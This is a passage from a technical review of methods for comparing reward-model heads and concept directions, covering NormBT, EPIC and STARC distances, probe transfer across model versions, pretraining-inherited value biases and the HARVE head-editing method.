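| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
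| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The gains were mostly in reasoning, as expected from the analysis, and accuracy in other categories sometimes fell slightly. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on the Skywork data, chat accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. In a smaller experiment with five random seeds per method, accuracy rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points on reasoning and 1.5 ± 0.6 points overall. The models trained with NormBT were also better at choosing the best of up to 402 responses, as judged by a larger reward model.

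Other ways of measuring distance didn't improve on the standard loss. Weighting pairs by the cosine between their hidden vectors gave an average of 71.9%, slightly below the standard loss, and using hidden vectors averaged over all tokens gave 69.7%. This supports the explanation, because only the distance at the last token appears in the head's gradient. Removing the running average lowered the result to 67.8%, but it also changes the overall step size, which may explain the drop.

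Calling the influence of distance spurious, as Xie and colleagues do, seems too strong for a head on a frozen backbone, where a pair with a small d contains little information about w. If some w makes all the Bradley-Terry probabilities correct, unlimited data and training would lead to the same reward gaps with or without NormBT. NormBT's weights matter because no linear head fits perfectly and developers usually make only one pass through the data. NormBT also amplifies near-duplicate pairs, whose labels may be little more than noise. Xie and colleagues argue that such pairs are rare in their curated datasets.

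So two heads trained on identical preferences can point in different directions because one developer used NormBT. A gap correlation shows how much of that difference affects the ranking of responses.

### Preference and attribute heads trained together

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train several heads jointly with one shared backbone. The preference head trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the attribute heads train by regression on ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. A raw cosine between the preference head and an attribute head would have every problem described above.

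Joint training on 40,000 preference pairs and the human ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset improved both kinds of head. With gemma-2b-it, the preference head's average score on RewardBench rose from 64.2% to 71.0%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the attribute heads' average score rose from 66.0% to 79.9%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the connection with a theorem that contains the covariance-weighted cosine in a different form. They define Σ_S as the second-moment matrix of difference vectors on the preference pairs, which is S with the training pairs as reference pairs. Let μ be the average of chosen minus rejected hidden vectors. Their proof replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which gives the preference head w_S = Σ_S⁻¹μ. They state that this substitution leaves the head's direction unchanged, which is true for normally distributed difference vectors but not in general, since the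 logistic loss gives less weight to pairs that the head already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

The theorem uses a coupling term α_k for each attribute head w_k. Substituting the formula for w_S turns α_k into w_SᵀΣ_S w_k, the numerator of the covariance-weighted cosine between w_S and w_k. Dividing it by w_SᵀΣ_S w_S gives the slope of the attribute gap against the preference gap, so a slope of 0.5 means that the attribute gap tends to grow by half a point for each point of the preference gap. Under the theorem, if the average slope is positive, a high preference reward guarantees a minimum average attribute score.

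Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption that the coupling is positive overall by equating α_k with the covariance between the attribute's ratings and the preference reward over all rated responses. That covariance is w_SᵀΣ_M w_k, where Σ_M is the second-moment matrix of pooled hidden vectors. The two expressions match only if Σ_S and Σ_M give the same result, and they can even differ in sign. This could plausibly happen with verbosity if prompts that call for long answers receive high rewards on average, but annotators prefer the shorter of two answers to the same prompt.

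The guarantee is also probably very loose. It subtracts an error term proportional to the greatest length of any hidden vector divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_S. If that length is 146 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0001, this ratio is 14,600. The measured improvements don't depend on the theorem, but they don't show how similar the heads are. One can measure that similarity by computing both heads' gaps on held-out pairs and correlating them, one attribute at a time.

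Some evidence suggests that attribute heads can differ substantially. Nadaf identified the ten network components that contribute most to the reward for each of four dimensions, including helpfulness, safety and correctness. On the Skywork model, which has one head, the lists for any two dimensions shared nine or ten components. On ArmoRM, which has 19 objectives, they shared only six to eight.

All these comparisons rely on the heads having the same backbone. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further training left the head of the Llama-based reward model essentially unchanged, although the head was free to change, so the raw cosine between the old and new heads was close to 1. But the activations changed a great deal. Before this training, the average hidden vectors of sound and harmful responses differed by 37 along the head's direction. After a control version of the training,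 they differed by only 3, even though the head's weights were nearly the same.

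## Comparing reward heads from separately trained models

Two separately trained reward models compute different hidden vectors for the same response, so the weights in their reward heads apply to different coordinates. Even if both models give every response the same reward, the raw cosine between their heads' weight vectors can be anything from −1 to 1. A sound comparison requires either using only the rewards or first finding how one model's coordinates relate to the other's.

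### Why coordinates do not carry over

Take a reward model with hidden vectors h and head w, and any invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix can undo). A second model could have hidden vectors Ah and the head A⁻ᵀw, which is w multiplied by the transposed inverse of A. Its rewards are identical to the first model's:

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

For example, the heads (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. They assign rewards of 4 and 2 to a response with hidden vector (3, 1). Let A = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The hidden vector becomes (6, 0.5) and the heads become (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). The rewards are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the heads has fallen from 0 to −0.88.

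Normalisation layers restrict A. The usual version divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives every vector with 4,096 entries a length of 64. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. If these learned numbers are all 1 and the vectors cover the whole sphere of radius 64, A can only rotate or reflect them. With other learned numbers, A can also stretch individual coordinates.

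Rotating a backbone's coordinates preserves the angle between two heads on that backbone but can change their angles with a head on another backbone. Suppose the second model's coordinates are the first model's turned by 90°, so that the hidden vector (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The head (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1), which still gives a reward of 4 but has a cosine of 0 with the original head. After a turn of 180° the cosine would be −1. There is no reason to expect two networks pretrained from different random weights to end up in the same orientation, and a random rotation in thousands of dimensions typically leaves a cosine close to 0. Often the cosine is undefined because the two models' hidden vectors have different numbers of entries, such as 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

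Starting both reward models from the same pretrained language model restricts A much more. The models then begin with identical hidden vectors for every text, and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to rotate them all. How far the two sets of vectors drift apart has to be measured.

### What linear identifiability promises

When models have different starting points, some matrix A may still relate their representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that such a matrix exists for a large family of models under certain conditions. Given an input x, these models assign an output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the last hidden vector and g(y) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token y.

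Suppose two such models, one written with primes, assign exactly the same probabilities. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b is then the same in both, which gives

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

Each pair of tokens supplies one linear equation. If the hidden vector has k entries, k pairs with linearly independent differences determine f′(x), and solving the equations gives f′(x) = A f(x) with the same A for every input. This requires at least k + 1 tokens. A language model with a 4,096-entry hidden vector and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has far more than enough.

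A reward model's head has only one row, so identical rewards give only one equation, w′·h′ = w·h, and leave the other 4,095 dimensions unconstrained. The theorem therefore applies to the language models that reward models start from, and it helps compare reward models only to the extent that preference training preserves the pretrained activations.

It also requires identical probabilities, which no two real language models have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) constructs pairs of models with small KL divergence but highly dissimilar hidden vectors, related by a nonlinear transformation. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory by dropping the requirement for enough varied outputs. It shows that, under suitable conditions, a linear property such as parallel differences between related words holds either in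 all language models with the same probabilities or in none. These results make a linear map a reasonable hypothesis for two pretrained backbones, but it still needs testing for each pair.

### Comparing rewards on shared pairs

The simplest comparison ignores hidden vectors and correlates the two models' reward gaps across the same reference pairs. For heads on one backbone, this correlation is the covariance-weighted cosine, but the method works equally well for models with different widths, different tokenisers, nonlinear heads or no head. The choice of A doesn't affect the correlation, because A doesn't change any reward.

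One can also correlate single rewards, provided that one first removes the prompt offsets. Suppose two models score two responses to each of two prompts:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1, centred | Model 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poem | 12 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Second poem | 10 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| First proof | −3 | 9 | +2 | +1 |
| Second proof | −7 | 7 | −2 | −1 |

The correlation of the original rewards is −0.92. Subtracting each prompt's average reward gives the centred columns, whose correlation is exactly 1. This subtraction is a simple case of canonicalisation, which replaces each group of equivalent reward functions with one standard member. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the centred correlation equals the correlation of reward gaps over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair counted in both orders.

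### EPIC and STARC

Researchers developed more general canonicalisation for agents that receive a reward at every step, where it also has to remove potential shaping (adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to s′). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

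R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E denotes an average over a random action A and random states S and S′, all drawn independently. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). This lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the term −R(s, A, S′) subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Shaping also adds γΦ(s′) for arriving at s′. But it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′), so the term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the added γΦ(s′). The last term removes the constant that remains.

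EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical reward functions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones. A correlation of 0.80 gives a distance of 0.32.

For a reward model, the prompt is s, the response is the action, and the episode ends at s′. The γR(s′, A, S′) term is therefore zero. The last term is the same for all responses, so it doesn't affect the correlation. This leaves the reward minus the average reward for that prompt, as in the table. So for models that score whole responses, EPIC is the correlation of centred rewards on a different scale. Its other terms matter only if a model gives rewards at intermediate steps.

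EPIC draws A without regard to the state, which causes problems for learned rewards. Applied literally to a reward model, it would, for example, score a poem as the answer to a request for a proof. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this step for evaluating learned reward functions outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Its alternative, DARD, averages over transitions that could actually follow. For reward models, the remedy is to average over responses written for the given prompt.

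Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the loss from optimising one reward function when another is the true one. The regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and K is how many times more often the optimised agent makes some transition than the comparison set contains it. Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards responses that were rare before. If it makes one kind of response 1,000 times as common as in the reference pairs, K is at least 1,000 and the bound is probably too large to be useful. As with a plain correlation, two models may agree on the reference pairs and disagree on the responses that optimisation later finds.

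*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a class of distances between reward functions. Each is computed by canonicalising both functions, dividing each by a measure of its size, and computing the distance between the results. One canonicalisation it proposes, Value-Adjusted Levelling, uses a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. It averages R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the states S′ that can follow, where V(s) is the expected total reward, discounted by γ, from following π from s onwards. For a reward model with the language model as π, this is the reward minus the average reward of the responses that the language model would write to the prompt. This avoids scoring responses that don't fit the prompt, such as a poem when the prompt asks for a proof.

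*STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions* proves that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. EPIC lacks this guarantee. Its regret bound uses ‖R‖, and adding a large prompt offset increases ‖R‖ without changing any decision about responses. STARC distances depend on the transitions between states, but this is not a problem for text, because each token is appended to the previous ones.

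Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measures of size and distance. Other choices affected the correlation even more, and one variant with EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052. In a simulated robot arm task, the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself should have been 0, but the estimate from samples was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reversed reward function. The estimates could therefore rank reward functions, but their absolute values meant little. None of these tests involved language models, and for whole responses a gap correlation serves most of the same purpose and requires estimating less.

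### Using one coordinate system for models with the same base

Correlating two models' rewards doesn't explain why the models differ. If both were trained from the same language model, their coordinates may still correspond closely enough to compare directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) measured how far such directions move. Its linear probes are classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, as a reward head does, but they separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

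The study covered four base models and two successors of each. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1, and the other was a chat model from the base model's own developer. Tsatsos trained each probe on the base model's activations at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and applied it unchanged to both successors. The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

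Tsatsos also computed each model's safety direction by subtracting the average activation for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones, then measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's. The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The base models' own AUCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931.

| Base model | Angle, distilled | AUC change, distilled | Angle, chat | AUC change, chat |
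|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The directions turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before, and the size of the angle didn't predict the change in AUC. On 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, another test set, AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned these by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

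If the two classes formed round clouds of equal width and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle. That cosine was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the distilled models, but the probes kept between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The evidence that probes keep more than the cosine is thin because it comes from only four model families.

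The choice of coordinates strongly affected the measured angles. To get the angles in the table, Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation on each coordinate. For the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair, this gave a cosine of 0.820 between the two safety directions, with an interval of ±0.007 over eight overlapping subsets of the prompts. Without the division, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 over the same subsets, so the angle varied from 51° to 8° depending on which prompts were left out. Tsatsos attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values. The best layer also varied between subsets, but that alone doesn't explain the range, because the scaled cosine hardly changed.

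The closest parallel to comparing reward heads is comparing the base model's probe with a new probe trained on the distilled model. The cosines between their weight vectors were 0.67 to 0.77, or angles of 40° to 48°, even though the base model's probe was nearly as accurate as the new one on the distilled model. Some of that angle is probably estimation noise, but Tsatsos didn't measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ.

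Even a successful transfer has limits. A score threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, so rankings held up better than absolute scores when the data changed. The base probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Both models can retain the same superficial signal, so agreement between them doesn't show that either detects real harm.

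Random initialization also makes reward heads hard to compare. Two reward models built from the same base usually start with different random heads, and training moves the hidden vectors along whatever direction the head has, as Hong and colleagues' gradient shows. The two heads could therefore be nearly perpendicular even if both models learned the same preferences. Scoring the second model's hidden vectors with the first model's head is a more direct test than computing the angle between the heads. High accuracy shows that the first head works on the second model's hidden vectors, but low accuracy may only reflect the different random starts. Developers planning such a comparison can avoid this ambiguity by giving both heads the same initial weights.

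The method is most useful for successive versions of one reward model, where the second starts from the first one's head. Even then, a small angle can mislead, because the activations may have changed. The Llama-based model's head stayed nearly the same while its activations changed a great deal.

### Fitting a map between activation spaces

If the models have different bases, one can try to estimate the matrix M that connects them. One runs both models on the same response pairs and fits M, usually by least squares, to predict the second model's difference vectors d₂ from the first model's difference vectors d₁. Since w₂·d₂ ≈ w₂·(Md₁) = (Mᵀw₂)·d₁, the second head becomes Mᵀw₂ in the first model's coordinates. With M = diag(2, 0.5), the head (0.5, 2) becomes (1, 1), as it should. Mᵀw₂ and w₁ multiply the same vectors, so one can compute their covariance-weighted cosine.

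Some evidence suggests that such maps fit. Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two sets of vectors. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional hidden vectors, the average correlation between two networks with different random starts came close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained on small images, it rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden vectors were more linearly related across models than those at three earlier layers. These four models came from one developer, so the result may not extend to models with different training data.

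M can fit the second model's activations well overall and still predict its rewards poorly. Suppose the second model's difference vectors have variances of 100 and 1 along two coordinates, and M predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all. M then explains 99% of the variance. But the head (0.1, 1) gets half the variance of its reward gaps from the second coordinate, and the carried head loses that half. One should therefore also check how well M predicts the second model's reward gaps, and check the fit separately along directions with little variance.

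A spurious fit is also most likely in those directions. With 4,096 coordinates and 5,000 pairs, least squares would explain about 82% of the variance of pure noise on the pairs used for fitting, so only the fit on new pairs is informative. Roeder and colleagues warn that noisy, low-variance dimensions can produce high correlations by chance, and they keep only the directions with the most variance before the analysis. This protects against noise but removes any low-variance direction that a head uses. Ridge regression penalises large entries in M, which weakens such directions instead of removing them.

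With ordinary least squares, we don't need to estimate M at all. Regressing the second model's reward gaps directly on d₁ gives exactly Mᵀw₂, with 4,096 numbers to estimate instead of nearly 17 million. The regression also splits the disagreement between the models into two parts. If R is the correlation between the second model's gaps and the regression's predictions, then on the pairs used for fitting

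gap correlation = R × covariance-weighted cosine of w₁ and Mᵀw₂.

Suppose the gap correlation is 0.6. If R is also 0.6, the cosine is 1, so the heads agree about everything that the first model's hidden vectors can express linearly, and the second model rewards something that isn't linearly available in the first. If R is 1, the cosine is 0.6, and the models weight the same information differently. Comparing outputs alone can't distinguish these cases, which is the best reason to fit a map. The result depends on the direction of the map, however, because the first model may predict the second's rewards better than the second predicts the first's.

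### What output comparisons have found

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* compared ten reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma, using only their rewards. Each model scored every token as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The paper then computed Kendall's τ between the models' rankings of the tokens they share. A τ of 0.4 means that two models rank 70% of token pairs the same way. Because τ depends only on the order of answers to one prompt, prompt offsets and differences in scale don't affect it.

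Although all the rankings correlated positively, two models from one developer had very different extremes. The one based on Gemma ranked "LOVE" highest and words for violence and slurs lowest. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" highest and mostly code fragments lowest. Both gave low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama model.

The paper also tried to predict how similar each pair of models would be. A shared base model, a shared developer, similar size and similar rank on RewardBench each predicted similarity on its own. In the best combined regression, a shared base raised τ by only 0.05, and rank explained most of the rest. This may understate the influence of the base, because base and rank were hard to separate. Three of the four Gemma models ranked 2, 3 and 5, and the six Llama models ranked between 10 and 20. If the regression included each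 model's correlation of 1 with itself, that also favoured rank, because the measure of rank similarity equals 1 only when a model is compared with itself.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the base model's influence more closely, using 54 variants of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency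 words for the Llama models.

The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma chat models gave each word, using the log-ratio from the implicit reward formula. They weighted this ratio by the average probability so that words neither model would use didn't dominate. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the Llama direction for all 21 combinations of model sizes.

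These published models also differ in training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues ran controlled experiments. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same 77,000 Skywork pairs and the same settings. They scored the word list with each model after every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four measurements, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the final gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. A model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two published models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, but their training method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities.

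The data and the loss were the same, so the difference must come from the starting models, which differ in size and tokeniser as well as in what they learned in pretraining. This fits the account of what preference data leave undetermined. Few training pairs resemble one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so the data constrain these reward gaps weakly and the pretrained backbone largely determines them. With more pairs, the data constrain the reward gaps better and the difference between the models shrinks.

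Comparing weights could not have established this, because the Llama and Gemma hidden vectors have different lengths and unrelated coordinates. The rewards don't show which features inside the networks carry the preference for freedom or love. Single words also may not represent longer answers, although the earlier paper found similar patterns in short multi-token responses. The results also weaken Gleave and colleagues' suggestion that, when reward models are clustered by distance, larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. If the models in a cluster share a base model, their agreement may come from that base and not from the human preferences they were trained on.

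## Comparing a reward head with a concept direction, and editing the head

To find out whether a reward model favours agreement with the user, researchers compare its head w with a concept direction v for agreement. The two vectors have the same number of entries, so their cosine is easy to compute, but the head maps a hidden vector to a reward, while the concept direction describes how a hidden vector changes when a response agrees more with the user. Adding v to a hidden vector h changes the reward by w·(h + v) − w·h = w·v, so w·v already measures how much the head rewards the concept.

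### Why the product survives a change of coordinates

A network that stores Ah instead of h needs the head A⁻ᵀw to give the same rewards. A concept direction is a difference between hidden vectors, so it changes in the same way they do and becomes Av. The product stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v

The cosine also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which do change. Suppose the head is (0.3, 1) and the concept direction is (1, 1). Their product is 1.3 and their raw cosine is 0.88. If the network stores the first coordinate ten times smaller, the head becomes (3, 1) and the concept direction becomes (0.1, 1). The concept and the reward for every response stay the same, and the product is still 1.3, but the cosine falls to 0.41.

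Comparing two heads requires S, the second-moment matrix of the difference vectors, because even their dot product depends on the coordinates. When we compare a head with a concept direction, we need S only to put the result in a sensible unit.

### Filters and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns in the analysis of brain recordings. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a quantity from a set of measurements. A pattern describes how the measurements change when that quantity changes. A reward head is a filter, and a difference of mean activations is a pattern. Haufe and colleagues warned that a filter can have a large weight on a measurement unrelated to the quantity it extracts.

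For example, suppose the first coordinate of h rises with both the accuracy and the length of a response, and the second rises only with its length. The head (1, −1) subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which leaves only accuracy. The second weight is as large as the first, but it only cancels the length in the first coordinate. It doesn't penalize long responses, although someone who knew that the second coordinate tracks length would probably read it that way. Making a response longer moves its hidden vector along (1, 1), whose dot product with the head is 0, so the reward doesn't change. Making it more accurate moves the vector along (1, 0), which raises the reward by 1. The raw cosine between the head and (1, 0) is only 0.71, even though the head measures accuracy perfectly.

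Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula for converting a filter into its pattern, which for a reward head is Sw / (wᵀSw). If accuracy and length in the example vary independently with variance 1, S has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula gives (1, 0), the accuracy direction.

Some researchers represent a concept by the weights of a linear probe. These weights are a filter, like a reward head, so we can compare a head with a probe the same way we compare two heads, using the covariance-weighted cosine.

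### A measure in units of the reward gap

The product w·v is in units of reward, and these units differ from model to model. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward gaps on the reference pairs removes the unit:

w·v / √(wᵀSw)

With S = diag(100, 1), the head (0.3, 1) gives a typical reward gap of √10 ≈ 3.2. Adding v = (1, 1) changes the reward by 1.3, which is 1.3 / 3.2 ≈ 0.41 typical gaps. The vector v should keep its length as a difference of means, because scaling it to length 1, as many researchers do, divides it by a number that depends on the coordinates.

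This measure is closely related to a correlation. For each reference pair, let c be the amount by which the first response exceeds the second on the concept, for example in hundreds of words, and count every pair in both orders. The matching pattern v is the average of c times d, divided by the average of c². It follows that

correlation of reward gap and c = (w·v / standard deviation of the gaps) × standard deviation of c.

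If every pair contrasts a response that has the property with one that lacks it, c is always 1 or −1 and v is the ordinary difference of means. The correlation is then the average reward gap in favour of the property divided by the root mean square gap. For example, if the gaps in four pairs are 2, −1, 3 and 0, the average is 1, the root mean square is 1.87, and the correlation is 0.53. This calculation needs only the rewards, so it also works for models without a linear head.

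When v is available but c isn't, one can compare w with S⁻¹v, the best linear estimator of the concept. The covariance-weighted cosine between them is w·v / √(wᵀSw · vᵀS⁻¹v), which is 0.41 in the example. Putting v itself into the formula for two heads gives 0.98, which is wrong because v is a pattern. It already reflects how much each coordinate varies, so multiplying it by S counts the variance twice.

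None of these measures shows that the concept itself causes the higher reward. If the agreeable responses used to estimate v are also longer, v reflects both agreeableness and length. Estimating v from pairs of responses that differ in only one property reduces this problem.

### Testing the concept results from reward-lens

Nadaf applied the *reward-lens* library to the Skywork model and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each model. The pairs covered helpfulness, safety and correctness (200 each) and verbosity (95).

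Nadaf computed six concept directions from pairs of contrasting texts and scaled each to length 1. The library then added multiples of each direction, from −2 to 2, to the activation at the last token and recorded the reward. The "dose-response slope" is the change in reward per unit added. The ratios below are the published slopes divided by the published cosines.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
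|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

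A linear head gives a straight dose-response line for any vector added just before it, even a random one, so the straight lines on the Skywork model don't show that it represents agreement as a linear direction. Nadaf takes them as a strong sign that it does, and presents the slopes as causal evidence. The slope is w·v, and since v has length 1, dividing the slope by the cosine gives the length of w for every concept. The Skywork ratios are almost constant. By default, the library adds v after the last layer and keeps the final normalisation step, which could explain the small variation. The slopes therefore seem to give the same information as the cosines. Adding v at an earlier layer would have been a more informative test, because the rest of the network would then have processed it.

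The ArmoRM ratios vary by more than a factor of two. Nadaf computed these cosines with the average of the 19 weight vectors, but the slopes come from the model's actual reward, which includes the gate and a further correction. The average is evidently a poor substitute for the direction that determines the reward. Rounding may add some scatter, since the models ran in a 16-bit format whose values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart.

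Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept, because its slopes are about 1% of Skywork's. Most of that difference in slopes comes from the models' different units of reward. Averaged over the four groups of pairs, the typical reward gap is 6.4 for Skywork and 0.06 for ArmoRM. Dividing the slopes by these gaps gives 0.11 to 0.16 for Skywork and 0.05 to 0.13 in absolute value for ArmoRM. For helpfulness, both are about 0.13. The comparison is rough, because a step of length 1 may not be equivalent in the two networks.

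Hedging and confidence also both have positive cosines with the Skywork head, which is odd because they are nearly opposites. The six directions may share a component, for instance if the examples that showed each concept were also better written. For some concepts, the library's behavioural tests give results with the opposite sign to the cosines. These tests compare two versions of a response meant to differ in one property, and report Cohen's d, the average reward difference divided by its standard deviation. On the Skywork model, d was −1.13 for longer versions and −2.08 for more confident ones, so the model penalised both, although the verbosity and confidence directions have positive cosines. Flattering agreement with a false claim had a d of −5.82. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This is possible, but each of these tests used only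 two or three pairs, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

### Why contributions to the reward differ from causes

Another use of the head is attribution, which divides the reward among the parts of the network. The final activation is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of 64 components, an attention block and a feedforward block (MLP) in each of 32 layers. The dot product of w with each output is that component's contribution to the reward. For the Skywork model, the last few MLPs almost always contributed most, and the running total reached half of the final gap about 90% of the way through the layers. For ArmoRM, it reached half after 64% to 78% of the layers on average, with much more variation between pairs.

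Patching tests what a component causes. Nadaf replaced one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response, ran the rest of the network again, and recorded the change in reward. This is slow, so the comparison with attribution used a single pair from each of three categories. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, here the sizes of the 64 contributions and of the 64 patching effects:

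| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed most to the gap, at 5.60, but had almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. The dot product of the first MLP's output with w leaves out the output's effect on the head through later layers.

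The patching effects need caution too. A change of 30 is nearly five times the average gap on the helpfulness pairs, so this patch probably did more than remove the reason for the preference. The software copies activations position by position, and two responses usually have different words in the same position, so patching the first layer may scramble the text. Three pairs per model are also too few to show how common the mismatch is. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a component's dot product with w as its importance. The product w·v gives the effect of a displacement that reaches the head, but not the effect of changing something earlier in the network.

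### HARVE: subtracting directions from the head

If w·v shows how strongly a head rewards some flaw, one can try to fix the model by changing w. This is the idea behind HARVE. The benchmark of planted flaws that Liu and colleagues built has 1,203 pairs, most of them about law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single flaw, such as an invented court case, at about the same length. HARVE uses 157 of the pairs to edit the head:

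1. Find the three or four kinds of flaw on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each kind, keep only the "fooled" pairs, in which the flawed response gets the higher reward.
3. Average the difference vectors (flawed minus sound) over these pairs and scale the result to length 1.
4. Compute the matrix P that projects any vector onto the space spanned by these directions.
5. Replace w with w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

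The method needs no gradient training and leaves the backbone unchanged. Liu and colleagues report that, on average across eight reward models, it raises accuracy on held-out pairs with the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points over the original models and by 13.7 over the better of two fine-tuned versions. The accuracies they give for each model imply larger average gains, 24.0 and 16.6 points. They also say that accuracy on the other flaws rose for all eight models, but their figures show that it fell for three, by up to 1.9 points.

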